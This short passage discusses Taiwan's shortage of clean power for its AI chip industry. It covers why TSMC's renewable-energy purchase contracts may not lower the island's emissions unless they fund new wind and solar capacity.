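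Money can't immediately overcome Taiwan's shortage of clean power. Yu (2026), in *Taiwan can power its AI chip boom — but not with green energy*, doubts that renewable sources can support the industry's expansion. If TSMC satisfies its customers by buying power from existing wind and solar farms, other Taiwanese users will have to use more power from gas and coal, and the island's emissions won't fall. TSMC has signed contracts that should eventually supply 15,800 GWh of renewable power a year, a little over half the electricity it used in 2025. These contracts will reduce Taiwan's emissions only to the extent that they fund wind and solar farms that wouldn't otherwise be built.
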